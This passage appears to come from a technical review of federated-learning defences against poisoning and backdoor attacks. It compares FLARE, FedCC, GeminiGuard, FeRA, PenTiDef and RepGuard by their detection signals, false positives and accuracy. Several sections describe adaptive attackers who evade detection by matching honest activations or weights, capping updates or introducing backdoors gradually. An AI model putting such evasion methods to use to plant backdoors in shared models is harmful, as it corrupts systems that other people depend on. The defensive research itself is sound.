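The first sum runs over pairs of different activations from Rᵢ, the second over pairs from Rⱼ, and the third over pairs with one from each. The Gaussian kernel k is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two models map the images to the same region, activations are as similar between the models as within each one, so the result is near zero. The result rises as the two sets of activations separate.

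The server then finds the half of the clients closest to each client and counts how often each one appears among the others' neighbours. If client i appears cᵢ times, its weight in the average is

Sᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ).

Wang and colleagues preferred counts to average distances because colluding attackers can make their activations almost identical, which lowers their average distance. A minority of attackers cannot gain enough votes by filling each other's neighbour lists.

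Although FLARE keeps every update in the average, its exponential weighting makes it nearly as harsh as a filter. A client that appears in seven lists gets e⁵ (about 148) times as much weight as one that appears in two. An honest client with unusual activations could therefore lose almost all its influence.

In Wang and colleagues' main backdoor tests, which used evenly divided data and one attacker among ten clients, the attack success rate was 0% under FLARE on all three datasets and 52% to 100% under Krum. On uneven data, where each client held only some of the classes, two backdoor attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5% of the time under FLARE, compared with 13% to 100% under four standard robust rules. Wang and colleagues did not report main-task accuracy for the uneven-data test, so it does not show how FLARE affected accuracy.

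Even on evenly divided data with no attackers, FLARE reached 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.6% for plain averaging. Wang and colleagues attribute FLARE's slightly lower accuracy under attack to the loss of the attacker's clean data, but the gap was about as large with no attacker. The uneven weighting of honest clients is a more likely cause. On the other two datasets, the gap without attackers was below one point.

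FLARE would miss a backdoor whose weights respond only to the trigger, because those weights would not affect activations on its clean probe images. The method relies on backdoor training also changing how the model processes ordinary images, and Wang and colleagues found that it consistently did. They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and added a penalty for differing from honest activations. The attacker escaped detection in two of the rounds, but the backdoor did not work in those rounds. This supports their view that it is hard to plant a working backdoor while hiding its effect on activations, although the penalty is only one way to design such an attack.

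### Centred kernel alignment

MMD compares where two models place a set of inputs. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how they arrange the inputs relative to one another. In the form given by *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on representation learning, the server would take m inputs and build a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of inputs in the first model, and a matrix L of the same similarities in the second. With H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, which subtracts the averages, the measure is

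HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It runs from 0 to 1, and it does not change if one model's activations are rotated or multiplied by a constant. (With a Gaussian kernel, the second property holds only if the kernel's width is scaled too.)

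Suppose one neuron responds to three images with 0, 0 and 3 in model A, 6, 6 and 0 in model B, and 0, 3 and 3 in model C. By Euclidean distance, A is closer to C (3) than to B (9). But A and B both separate the third image from the first two, while C separates the first from the other two. CKA with a linear kernel reflects this pattern, with a value of 1 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C. It ignores differences of scale and offset that may mean little, so it appeals to researchers who want to tolerate variation among honest clients.

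### FedCC

Jeong, Son and colleagues (2022), in *FedCC*, used CKA to filter clients. The server works through these steps in each round:

1. It takes the penultimate layer of the shared model and of each client's model.
2. It computes the CKA between the shared layer and each client's layer, using a Gaussian kernel.
3. It splits the clients into two clusters by these scores, and treats the larger cluster as honest.
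4. It averages the penultimate layer over the larger cluster only, giving more weight to clients with higher scores.
5. It averages every other layer over all the clients, again weighted by score.

Jeong and colleagues describe FedCC as comparing penultimate-layer representations, but their algorithm applies CKA to that layer's weights, not to its activations on data. The rows of the weight matrix in effect take the place of the inputs, so the server needs no probe images. Because FedCC measures the similarity of weights, in an unusual way, its results are not evidence that activations separate attackers from honest clients.

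The last step lets suspected attackers keep some influence. If seven honest clients score 0.9 and three attackers score 0.5, the attackers contribute 19% of every layer except the penultimate one, compared with 30% under equal weighting. Jeong and colleagues chose this to preserve useful knowledge in the other layers.

The FedCC paper's most useful experiment for comparing signals changed only the method's similarity measure. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. Two attacks were untargeted, one designed to defeat the median and the other to defeat multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. The last column gives the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen answer under a backdoor attack.

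| Measure | Accuracy, median attack | Accuracy, multi-Krum attack | Accuracy, backdoor attack | Backdoor confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 41.00% | 43.24% | 54.62% | 0.0118 |
| CKA, linear kernel | 13.13% | 39.55% | 49.53% | 0.0616 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 40.90% | 32.27% | 50.51% | 0.00009 |
| Euclidean distance | 27.82% | 41.57% | 52.20% | 0.0015 |
| Cosine similarity | 33.90% | 10.04% | 53.66% | 0.0529 |

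The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Against the multi-Krum attack, the model was no better than random guessing among ten classes with cosine similarity, but reached 43% accuracy with Gaussian CKA. When all clients had the same mix of data, accuracy was 68.8% with cosine similarity and 70.2% with Gaussian CKA. The large gap therefore appeared only with uneven data, as the optimistic view would predict.

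The results in the table do not improve steadily as the measures become more sophisticated. Euclidean distance came within two points of Gaussian CKA against the multi-Krum attack, and MMD almost equalled Gaussian CKA against the median attack. Changing CKA's kernel from Gaussian to linear lowered the figure in one column by 28 points. Gaussian CKA had the highest accuracy throughout, but MMD and Euclidean distance suppressed the backdoor more strongly. The figures are single values without a margin of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

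Jeong and colleagues also compared FedCC with other defences, including Bulyan, which combines Krum and the trimmed mean. They used ten clients, three of them malicious. These are the accuracies on uneven data.

| Rule | Clothing, Krum attack | CIFAR-10, Krum attack | Clothing, median attack | CIFAR-10, median attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.1% | 33.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 16.5% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 25.1% |
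| Multi-Krum | 45.9% | 20.5% | 66.8% | 45.4% |
| Bulyan | 13.4% | 19.2% | 64.1% | 32.5% |
| Median of each weight | 57.1% | 35.7% | 68.9% | 40.2% |
| FLARE | 49.5% | 17.0% | 52.3% | 14.6% |
| FedCC | 71.1% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 47.9% |

Under the Krum attack, Krum, multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLARE all did worse than plain averaging. Jeong and colleagues attributed this to poor identification of the malicious clients. A server that discards honest updates and keeps malicious ones raises the malicious share of the updates it combines, so it can easily do more harm than one that discards nothing. The harm depended on the attack, since under the median attack plain averaging collapsed and every robust rule beat it.

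FLARE's low scores are puzzling, since Wang and colleagues had found it among the best defences against similar attacks. Uneven data cannot be the whole reason, because the results also differ on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data. Under a Krum attack, again with three attackers among ten clients, FLARE scored 66.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 25.8% in Jeong and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks and training schedules. When the same defence's score can differ by 40 points between two papers, a ranking in either one is weak evidence about which signal is better in general.

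FedCC's accuracy fell as the number of attackers rose from one to four. Jeong and colleagues attribute this mainly to having fewer clients left to average, rather than to accepting attackers. If so, even a very good signal would not remove the loss, because excluding the attackers would still leave fewer clients to average.

### Comparing how models group examples

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for the optimistic view in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, where they measured how many honest clients their filter rejected. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean images or texts from each class. For each pair of examples, it computes the cosine distance between the model's two output vectors. With ten classes, this gives about half a million distances per client, which together show which examples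 the model gives similar outputs for.

The server then compares two clients, with lists of distances u and v, by the Pearson distance

d(u, v) = 1 − Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²),

where ū and v̄ are the averages. Like CKA, this ignores differences of scale. Zhang, Xue and colleagues rejected Euclidean distance at this step because clients' models can differ in scale for innocent reasons.

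The local outlier factor turns these distances into a suspicion score. It compares how closely other clients surround a client's neighbours with how closely they surround the client itself. A client inside a dense group scores about 1, and the filter rejects clients that score above 1.5. The server recomputes the scores after each rejection to catch more attackers without lowering this threshold. Two attackers with similar models can keep each other's scores low because they are neighbours. Once the server removes one, the other's neighbours are mostly honest clients, so its score rises.

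If some attackers still score below the threshold, the server lowers it, but only when the remaining suspects are further from the other clients than a set limit. The limit is the largest average distance seen among honest clients in early rounds. This protects honest clients as long as no attacker was active in those rounds and honest clients do not drift further apart later.

Across five datasets, with up to 40% of clients malicious, the filter wrongly rejected 1.4% of honest clients on evenly divided data and 1.6% on uneven data. It missed no attackers on the even data and 0.6% on the uneven data. The filter of Li and colleagues, which scores updates by how badly a neural network reconstructs them, rejected 23% and 25% of honest clients in the same tests and also missed more attackers. The new method therefore reduced both errors at once, which changing the threshold on a fixed score cannot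 do. However, Li and colleagues used the mean score as their threshold, which probably accounts for part of their higher false-positive rate, so the signal probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The data were also only mildly uneven, with a Dirichlet α of 0.9, compared with 0.2 in Jeong and colleagues' tests.

Even so, filtering can reduce accuracy when clients' data are uneven. One test used images of clothing, with an apple logo as the backdoor trigger. On evenly divided data, the filter cut the attack success rate from 79.7% to 0.1%, and accuracy hardly changed, from 86.8% under plain averaging to 86.4%. On uneven data, it cut the success rate from 50.7% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 81.7%. Plain averaging keeps the attackers' clean data, and when data are uneven, other clients may have no substitute for some of it. A filter can therefore lose accuracy even if it removes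 only malicious clients, though this one may also have rejected some honest ones.

### When honest representations differ

Representation signals can reduce false positives only if honest clients' representations vary less than their weights do. Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these representations are in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*. Their measure records which neurons switch on for each of 128 probe images. Two images count as similar in a layer if they switch on mostly the same neurons, and a client counts as unusual if its model groups the images differently from the shared model.

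In tests with ten clients and α = 1, Pérez-Corral and colleagues corrupted one client's data with changes such as noise, rotation or blurring, and that client stood out clearly every time. In a separate experiment with no corrupted client, the honest clients began to separate as the data became more uneven. They all settled at similar values at α = 10, but when the data was more uneven, at α = 0.1, some stayed far from the rest throughout training. A filter that rejected persistent outliers would have rejected these honest clients, and longer observation would only have strengthened the apparent evidence against them. The researchers did not test whether the corrupted client would still have stood out at α = 0.1.

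*FedEDAuth* (2026), a system for detecting counterfeit computer chips, compares the distributions of clients' embeddings, or internal representations. It identified all five compromised clients among 50 without flagging an honest one. The paper similarly warns that honest embeddings may vary more when data are uneven, which could narrow the gap between honest and compromised clients.

The rule that turns similarity scores into decisions can also fail, even when most clients are honest. FedCC always forms two clusters and accepts the larger. Suppose four honest clients score 0.9, three honest clients with unusual data score 0.6, and three attackers score 0.55. The natural split puts the four typical clients in one cluster and the other six in the second. FedCC would exclude the four typical clients from the penultimate layer and accept all three attackers. Even with no attackers, it would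 exclude the smaller cluster.

Random selection can also give attackers a majority. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten each round, attackers will outnumber honest clients in about 4% of rounds. If the attackers' updates stay together in those rounds, they will form the larger cluster, however well the measure separates them from honest updates.

Some methods avoid comparing clients with the majority by judging each model on its own, but they depend more heavily on the probe data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, give the server one example of each class and measure how well a model separates them. They scale each example's embedding to length 1, put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix P, and compute

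G = PPᵀ.

Each entry of G is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two classes. With ten classes, the norm of G (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 3.2 if the embeddings are all at right angles to one another and 10 if they are identical. A high norm suggests a damaged model, so the server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms.

This worked well against most of the untargeted attacks in their tests. But it failed against one of the attacks on all three datasets when the probe set lacked some classes. An attacker can damage how the model handles one class without affecting its embeddings of the classes the server checks. Missing classes could also harm honest clients in defences like FLARE, which probes with a single class. A client with no examples of that class may drift on those inputs, and so look unusual because the server chose to check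 them.

FedGraM also rejects many honest clients by design. In the standard test, 10% of clients were malicious and about 50 took part in each round, so a typical round had five attackers and 15 rejections. Even with a perfect ranking, FedGraM would reject ten of the 45 honest clients, or 22%. Wu and colleagues found that discarding about 30% of clients barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a test without attackers at α = 1, but discarding 40% reduced accuracy on every dataset. Good accuracy therefore does not always require a low false-positive rate, at least when there are many clients and their data overlap.

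Wu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own signal. The attackers trained their models to spread embeddings as widely as possible while ignoring the correct labels, which produced low norms and useless models. On CIFAR-10 at α = 10, accuracy fell to 22%. But these models' weights were far from the honest ones, and when the server applied a trimmed mean to the updates that passed the filter, accuracy recovered to 72%. The attackers could fool the representation check only by making their weights stand out. GeminiGuard, a defence that combines both types of signal, is designed to exploit this kind of conflict.

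## Defences that combine weight and representation similarity

An attacker who hides from one check may become easier to detect with another, as happened to the attackers Wu and colleagues studied. A second check can also help against attackers who don't adapt, since two noisy signals usually carry more information than one. The benefit depends on how the server combines the signals and on whether the two checks make errors on the same clients.

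### What a second signal can add

In the earlier example with 80 honest clients and 20 attackers, a threshold of 1 catches 84.1% of attackers and wrongly flags 15.9% of honest clients. Suppose the server has two signals this good, one based on weights and one on representations, and their errors are independent.

If the server rejects every client that either signal flags, an attacker escapes only when both signals miss it, which happens 2.5% of the time (0.159²). But each honest client must pass both tests, so the false-positive rate rises to about 29%. If the server rejects only clients that both signals flag, it catches about 71% of attackers and rejects 2.5% of honest clients.

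The server can also add the two scores and apply one threshold to the total. This makes better use of the signals, because a very high score on one can outweigh a borderline score on the other. The last column of the table shows how one signal alone would perform if the server moved its threshold to catch the same share of attackers.

| Rule for two independent signals | Attackers rejected | Honest rejected | Honest rejected by one signal |
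|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either flags | 97.5% | 29% | 48% |
| Reject if both flag | 71% | 2.5% | 7% |
| Reject if the sum is high | 97.7% | 20% | 50% |

All three rules beat a single signal, but by less if the errors are correlated. The sum of the two scores has a mean of 0 for honest clients and 4 for attackers, and its standard deviation is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores within each group. With ρ = 0, catching 97.7% of attackers means rejecting 20% of honest clients, or 16 of the 80. With ρ = 0.5, it means rejecting 38%, or 30 clients. With ρ = 1, the second signal adds no information, and the rule again rejects 50%.

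Uneven data across clients probably increase the correlation between weight similarity and representation similarity. An honest client that holds only two classes trains unusual weights, and those weights determine its activations, so both signals may wrongly flag it for the same reason.

A poor second signal can make a defence worse. If its scores have the same distribution for attackers and honest clients, adding it with equal weight means that, at a threshold that catches 97.7% of attackers, the share of honest clients wrongly flagged rises from 50% to 72%.

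*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines the cosine, Euclidean and Manhattan distances between updates. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Each measure did poorly alone, and which one mattered most depended on the attack. Cosine and Manhattan together gave the best protection against the stealthiest attack. The method weights the measures by whitening, which rescales them and removes the correlation between them, so that two measures carrying largely the same information are not counted twice. However, whitening cannot add new evidence. In the example with ρ = 0.5, both signals are equally good, so the plain sum is already the best weighting and the figure stays at 38%.

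Two measures may also provide less separate evidence than you would expect from their names. The defence in *Resisting Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Distance and Trust Assessment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares clients on both weights and gradients. But the server computes each gradient by subtracting the same shared model from the client's weights, so the Euclidean distance between two clients is the same for both.

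### How GeminiGuard works

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, designed GeminiGuard to combine weights with activations. They argue that the two kinds of analysis fail against different attacks and different kinds of uneven data, so each can cover for the other. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's update to the shared model, which gives the client's full weights wᵢ.
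2. It computes the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between every pair of clients, and appends each client's two totals to its weights.
3. It groups the clients by K-means, which places a set number of centres, assigns each client to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats.
4. It drops every client that is further than a cut-off τ from its nearest centre.
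5. It runs the remaining models on 50 samples of its own and records the activations of every layer except the output.
6. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy between each pair of models' activations, and averages these distances for each client.
7. It turns the averages into trust scores and uses them as weights when it averages the updates.

The features in the second step are

zᵢ = [wᵢ ; Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) ; Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖], summed over the other clients j.

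The server chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest average silhouette coefficient across clients. A client's coefficient is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other clients in its cluster and b is its average distance to the clients in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart.

GeminiGuard keeps any client close to a cluster centre, whereas FedCC keeps only the larger of two clusters. GeminiGuard can therefore keep a group of honest clients who share unusual data, but also attackers who send similar updates.

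Suppose one number describes each client. Six typical honest clients are at 0, an honest client with unusual data is at 3, and three colluding attackers are at 10. The silhouette coefficient is higher for two clusters than for three (0.93 against 0.90), so the honest clients form one cluster and the attackers the other. The honest centre is at 0.43, which is 2.57 away from the unusual client, while the attackers are exactly at their own centre. As the server tightens the cut-off, it rejects the unusual honest client first and the typical ones next, but never an attacker. An isolated client is sure to avoid rejection only if K-means gives it a cluster of its own.

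The cosine term may also add little, because GeminiGuard compares whole models instead of updates. For example, if the shared model is (10, 0) and two clients send the opposite updates (0, 1) and (0, −1), the cosine similarity is −1 between the updates but 0.98 between the resulting models.

If dᵢ is client i's average distance from the other models' activations, its trust score is

Sᵢ = exp(1/(T·dᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(1/(T·dₖ)),

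where T is a temperature that sets how sharply trust falls with distance. This weighting can be gentle or harsh. With T = 1, a client twice as far from the others as its neighbour gets 61% of the neighbour's weight if their distances are 2 and 1, but less than 1% if they are 0.2 and 0.1.

Averaging distances brings back a weakness that FLARE avoids by counting neighbours. For example, with ten clients, any two honest models might be 0.7 apart, the attackers' models identical, and each attacker's model 1 away from every honest model. With two attackers, the average distance is 0.77 for honest clients and 0.89 for attackers, so honest clients get more trust. With four attackers, the averages are 0.83 and 0.67, so attackers get more. This is plausible given Lyu and colleagues' measurements, in which malicious models were usually closer to one another than to honest ones, and the distances became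 harder to tell apart on uneven data.

The second stage scores only the clients that passed the first, so it cannot restore an honest client that the first stage dropped. *FedSurrogate* uses only weights, but it both removes suspicious clients from the trusted group and readmits some suspects, based on how their deeper layers have aligned with the average change over many rounds. Its cut-off for readmission cannot exceed the suspects' median score, so it readmits at most about half of them in a round, even if all are honest.

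### What GeminiGuard achieved

Lyu and colleagues used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and drew ten clients each round. They tested handwritten digits, images of clothing, CIFAR-10 and a set of tweets labelled positive or negative. Besides an even split, they used five kinds of uneven data:

- mixes of labels drawn from a Dirichlet distribution
- one main class per client
- only two classes per client
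- a different amount of noise in each client's data
- datasets of very different sizes

Few earlier evaluations had covered more than two of these. The comparison included nine other defences, among them FLARE and FLTrust. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as an update the server computes from its own clean data.

In the reported backdoor results, which cover three datasets, five attacks and six data splits, GeminiGuard held the attack success rate to 1% or less in 85 of the 90 combinations. The highest rate was 1.11%. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, the average attack success rate over the five attacks was 0.3% with GeminiGuard, 9.7% with FLARE and 15.1% with FLTrust.

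Some of these attack success rates are lower than ordinary mistakes would produce. The tweet classifier chooses between two answers and got 71–79% of tweets right without an attack. If triggered tweets were typical, even a clean model would give the attacker's answer to roughly a quarter of them by mistake. A success rate near 1% suggests that the triggered tweets were unusually easy to classify, or that the measure counts only some wrong answers. The ranking of the defences could still be right if the same measure was used for all of them.

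For untargeted attacks, Lyu and colleagues report the accuracy of GeminiGuard under attack and of plain averaging with no attack. The two can be compared across three attacks, four datasets and six data splits, which gives 72 comparisons. GeminiGuard under attack was less accurate in 61 of them and more accurate in 11. Across all 72, its accuracy was 1.0 percentage point lower on average. The table breaks this down by data split, with 12 comparisons in each row.

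| Clients' data | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 1.21 | 3.92 |
| Dirichlet label mixes | 0.87 | 2.06 |
| One main class | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Two classes only | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| Different noise | 1.84 | 4.25 |
| Different sizes | 0.87 | 2.04 |

These losses are small for a defence that defeats a serious attack, and they are no larger on uneven data in general. The largest average loss came with noisy data, which Lyu and colleagues describe as the easiest uneven setting, although a filter that rejected clients for unusual labels should do the most harm when each client has only two classes. One possible reason is that noise makes a few clients unusual in a way that no other client shares, whereas several clients may hold the same pair of classes.

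Such explanations are tentative because the differences seem to be about as large as chance variation. In one comparison on clothing images, for example, accuracy was 2.35 points higher under attack than without one. The losses could also have come from GeminiGuard rejecting honest clients or giving them little weight, letting some malicious updates through, or losing the attackers' clean data.

Three measurements that the paper lacks would help to separate these causes. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many honest clients the first stage rejected or how many attackers it caught. They do not run GeminiGuard without an attack, which would show how much the defence alone reduces accuracy. They also report only success rates for backdoors and only accuracy for untargeted attacks, so no run has both. The results show strong protection with a small total loss of accuracy, but they do not show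 how much accuracy the server lost in exchange for detection.

### Does GeminiGuard need both halves?

The ablations remove parts of the defence to see what they contribute, but they always keep both stages. One ablation varied the features used for clustering on CIFAR-10 under a single backdoor attack. With weights alone, the attack's success rate was between 0.7% and 1.6% across the six splits. It reached 3.0% with cosine similarity alone and 5.0% with Euclidean distance alone, both in the split with two classes per client.

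Another test changed how many layers the second stage compares. The success rate ranged from 1.3% to 2.2% with only the penultimate layer, and from 0.5% to 0.9% with three layers. It fell with each added layer in all six splits. This consistent fall is more convincing than any single difference, because the paper gives three different success rates (0.98%, 0.50% and 0.10%) for what appears to be the full defence on evenly divided data.

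Even the weakest of these variants beat most of the other defences by a wide margin, so most of the protection must come from something that the ablations never removed. A comparison with FLARE suggests that this may be the weight filter. Both FLARE and the one-layer version of GeminiGuard compare penultimate activations by maximum mean discrepancy, but GeminiGuard filters on weights first. The same attack succeeded 9–19% of the time against FLARE and about 2% or less against GeminiGuard. However, the two defences also use different probe samples and different rules for turning distances into trust, which could explain the gap instead. Running GeminiGuard with each stage switched off in turn would show how much the weight filter contributes.

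The server's 50 samples do not have to match the clients' data. When Lyu and colleagues replaced each sample set with one from a related dataset, such as film reviews instead of tweets, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 1.2%.

The GeminiGuard paper also introduces an attack on both signals at once. The attacker trains the backdoor and the ordinary task together, with one penalty for weights far from the average honest model and another for hidden layers that differ from the honest ones. On all five kinds of uneven data, the attack succeeded often against an undefended server and much less often against GeminiGuard. This suggests that an attacker has difficulty satisfying both checks while still planting a working backdoor. However, because the penalties pull attackers towards the honest average, the test does not cover attackers who form a tight cluster of their own, which the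 first stage is built to accept.

### FeRA and clients that vary too little

Most defences look for clients that differ too much from the others. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) argues that a backdoor can also make a client's representations too uniform. A reliable backdoor has to send every triggered input to the same small region of the model's internal space, whereas honest training on varied data changes the representations of different inputs in different ways. In the paper's measurements, the five largest components of this variation were on average 68% smaller for malicious clients.

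Their defence, FeRA, runs each client's model and the shared model on 64 images and records the penultimate activations. If Hᵢ and H are the two tables of activations, the client's change is Δᵢ = Hᵢ − H. FeRA computes

σᵢ = λ_max(Cov(Δᵢ)) and ‖Δᵢ‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of Δᵢ).

The first number measures how much the change varies from image to image in the direction where it varies most. The second measures the total size of the change. FeRA rescales both and combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

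A first filter then flags a client if its combined score and its weights' cosine similarity to the shared model are both in the lower half of the round, and its weights' similarity to their closest match among the other clients is in the top 30% or 40%, depending on the experiment. The last condition targets attackers who train towards the same backdoor. A second filter flags a client whose σᵢ is far above the median, to catch attackers who inflate their updates. If either filter flags a client, the server multiplies its update by 0.1 instead of dropping it.

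This design protects honest clients who make large, varied changes to the model, up to the limit set by the second filter. Clients whose data the shared model already fits are at risk, because training barely changes their representations.

The two filters cover different attacks. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the first filter alone cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from 95.2% to 1.7%, and adding the second made little difference. Against another attack, which deliberately adds variation, the success rate stayed at 95.5% with the first filter alone and fell to 1.8% with both. σᵢ comes from activations, so this test shows the value of flagging both very low and very high variation. It does not show the value of adding weights to representations, because Obioma and colleagues never removed only the weight conditions.

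They report how many clients FeRA flagged at several settings of the first filter. Each setting gives the share of clients that meet the conditions for variation, alignment with the shared model, and similarity to another client, in that order.

| Share meeting each condition | Attackers flagged | Honest flagged | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 94% | 16% | 90.6% | 3.2% |
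| 50%, 50%, 30% (first run) | 94% | 26% | 90.5% | 1.5% |
| 50%, 50%, 30% (second run) | 94% | 16% | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| 50%, 50%, 30% (third run) | 94% | 36% | 90.1% | 2.4% |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | 100% | 36% | 85.6% | 0.6% |

If the three conditions were independent, these figures imply that the first filter would flag roughly 3% of clients at the narrowest setting, 7.5% at the middle one and 14% at the widest. FeRA flagged between 16% and 36% of honest clients. The second filter probably explains little of the difference, since the whole defence had false-positive rates of 1–5% in its own tests against a different attack. The conditions therefore seem to pick out many of the same honest clients, so requiring all three protects those clients much less than it would if the conditions were independent.

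The widest setting appears to trade accuracy for detection. It caught every attacker and had the lowest attack success rate, but its accuracy was about five points lower. Obioma and colleagues attribute the drop to losing too many honest clients. Yet one run at the middle setting flagged the same 36% of honest clients and kept 90.1% accuracy, so the number flagged cannot fully explain the drop. Which clients the filter flagged may have mattered more. Chance may also have contributed, because another test in the paper gives 87.2% accuracy for nearly the same configuration. The precision figures reported with these rates also imply that about a quarter to a third of the clients were malicious, not the stated 10%, so the rates may cover only some rounds.

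FeRA's other results suggest that it loses more accuracy when the data are more uneven. With evenly divided data and no attack, its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 88.7% for plain averaging. Under attack, FeRA was 0.6–0.7 points below plain averaging at α = 0.5 and α = 0.7, but 4.2 points below at α = 0.2 (84.1% compared with 88.3%). Obioma and colleagues attribute most of this larger gap to the difficulty of learning from uneven data. The defence is a more likely cause, because plain averaging learned from equally uneven data. FeRA may have weakened honest updates or lost the attackers' clean data. FLTrust was 1.9 points more accurate than FeRA at α = 0.2, but the backdoor worked on 10.4% of triggered images, compared with 1.7% under FeRA.

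Detection also weakened at α = 0.1. The average success rate across eight attacks was 7.6%, up from 1.9% at α = 0.2, and three attacks exceeded 12%. When all ten clients took part in every round at α = 0.5, FeRA cut the success rate from 91.5% to 1.9% and exactly matched the accuracy of plain averaging. The trade-off therefore varies with the training conditions.

FeRA's results also conflict with GeminiGuard's on whether using more layers helps. FeRA held the attack success rate to 1.4% using only the penultimate layer, but the rate rose to 92.8% when Obioma and colleagues added an early and a middle layer. They suggest that the extra dimensions hid the low variation of malicious clients among the ordinary differences between honest ones, much as a useless second score can hide a useful one when the two are weighted equally. Both findings can be right because the two defences measure different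 things, but adding more representation data does not always improve the signal.

Attackers who knew about several of FeRA's measures had limited success. They capped the size of their updates, blended them with the direction of honest updates and introduced the backdoor gradually. The backdoor worked on 10.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, but on less than 0.5% of those in four other datasets.

### PenTiDef against FLARE and FedCC

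*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into industrial networks, uses one signal instead of two. It compresses the penultimate-layer weights of each client's model with an autoencoder, a network trained to shorten data and rebuild them. As in FedCC, the server then compares the result with the shared model by CKA, splits the clients into two clusters and averages only the updates in the larger one. PenTiDef again uses the layer's weights and not its activations, so it does not test whether combining the two helps.

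Phan and colleagues compared PenTiDef with FLARE and FedCC by training models to label network traffic as benign or malicious. They used two datasets, 20 clients and ten rounds of training. The table averages the results over both datasets and four untargeted attacks. Phan and colleagues do not name the measure, but it appears to be accuracy.

| Clients' data and share of attackers | No defence | FLARE | FedCC | PenTiDef |
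|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 10% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Even, 40% | 62.4% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 94.6% |
| Uneven, 10% | 42.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Uneven, 40% | 41.1% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 91.1% |

PenTiDef had the best average in every row, and its lead grew mainly with the number of malicious clients. With 40% malicious clients, it was 3.5 points ahead of the next best defence on both even and uneven data. This lead is uncertain because the paper's results for the same defence vary by more than 3.5 points. For one attack on uneven data with 40% malicious clients, PenTiDef scored 89% in the comparison with other defences but 95% in a later comparison of network types, for what appears to be the same test.

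With evenly divided data and 40% attackers, most honest clients had CKA scores above 0.8 and most attackers had scores below 0.6. On uneven data, honest clients' scores fell by about 0.1. If attackers' scores stayed the same, this would roughly halve the gap between the groups.

In these tests, filtering with any of the three defences worked far better than no defence. The results do not show whether PenTiDef gave up accuracy to improve detection, because Phan and colleagues report neither the share of honest clients rejected nor the accuracy of a model trained without attackers. Accuracy was lower on uneven data under every defence, but that may be because uneven data is harder to learn from.

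### Repeated runs and stronger triggers

The results for GeminiGuard and PenTiDef are single figures without a margin of error. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) repeated each test six times with different random seeds. They too studied intrusion detection, partly on a version of one of PenTiDef's datasets, but with 13 classes of traffic instead of two. Their defence, RepGuard, adds up three signals: how closely the penultimate activations of a client's model match those of a model the server trains on its own trusted data, how closely the two models' outputs match, and how accurate the client's model is on the trusted data.

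When up to two of ten clients are malicious, RepGuard keeps the six with the highest totals. It therefore rejects at least two honest clients, even if it ranks every malicious client last. The server then averages the accepted updates and mixes the result with the update from its own model.

The main test combined sign-flipped updates with a backdoor. Tusar and Sazid measured each model's usefulness by macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Macro-F1 was 0.30 with plain averaging, 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard. RepGuard therefore produced the most useful model of the three, even though it rejected a quarter or more of the honest clients. But the backdoor worked on 93–97% of triggered inputs under all three methods, so the extra signals improved ordinary performance but not protection against this backdoor.

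The attack's success depended on the strength of the trigger, a fixed amount that the attacker adds to some features of the traffic, measured in standard deviations. At 0.5, the attack succeeded 10% of the time with RepGuard, 23% with FLTrust and 40% with plain averaging. At 2 and above, it nearly always succeeded whatever the defence. At 1, it succeeded 49% of the time with RepGuard. This rate fell to 12% only when Tusar and Sazid let the server test for the attacker's exact trigger, which a real server would not know.

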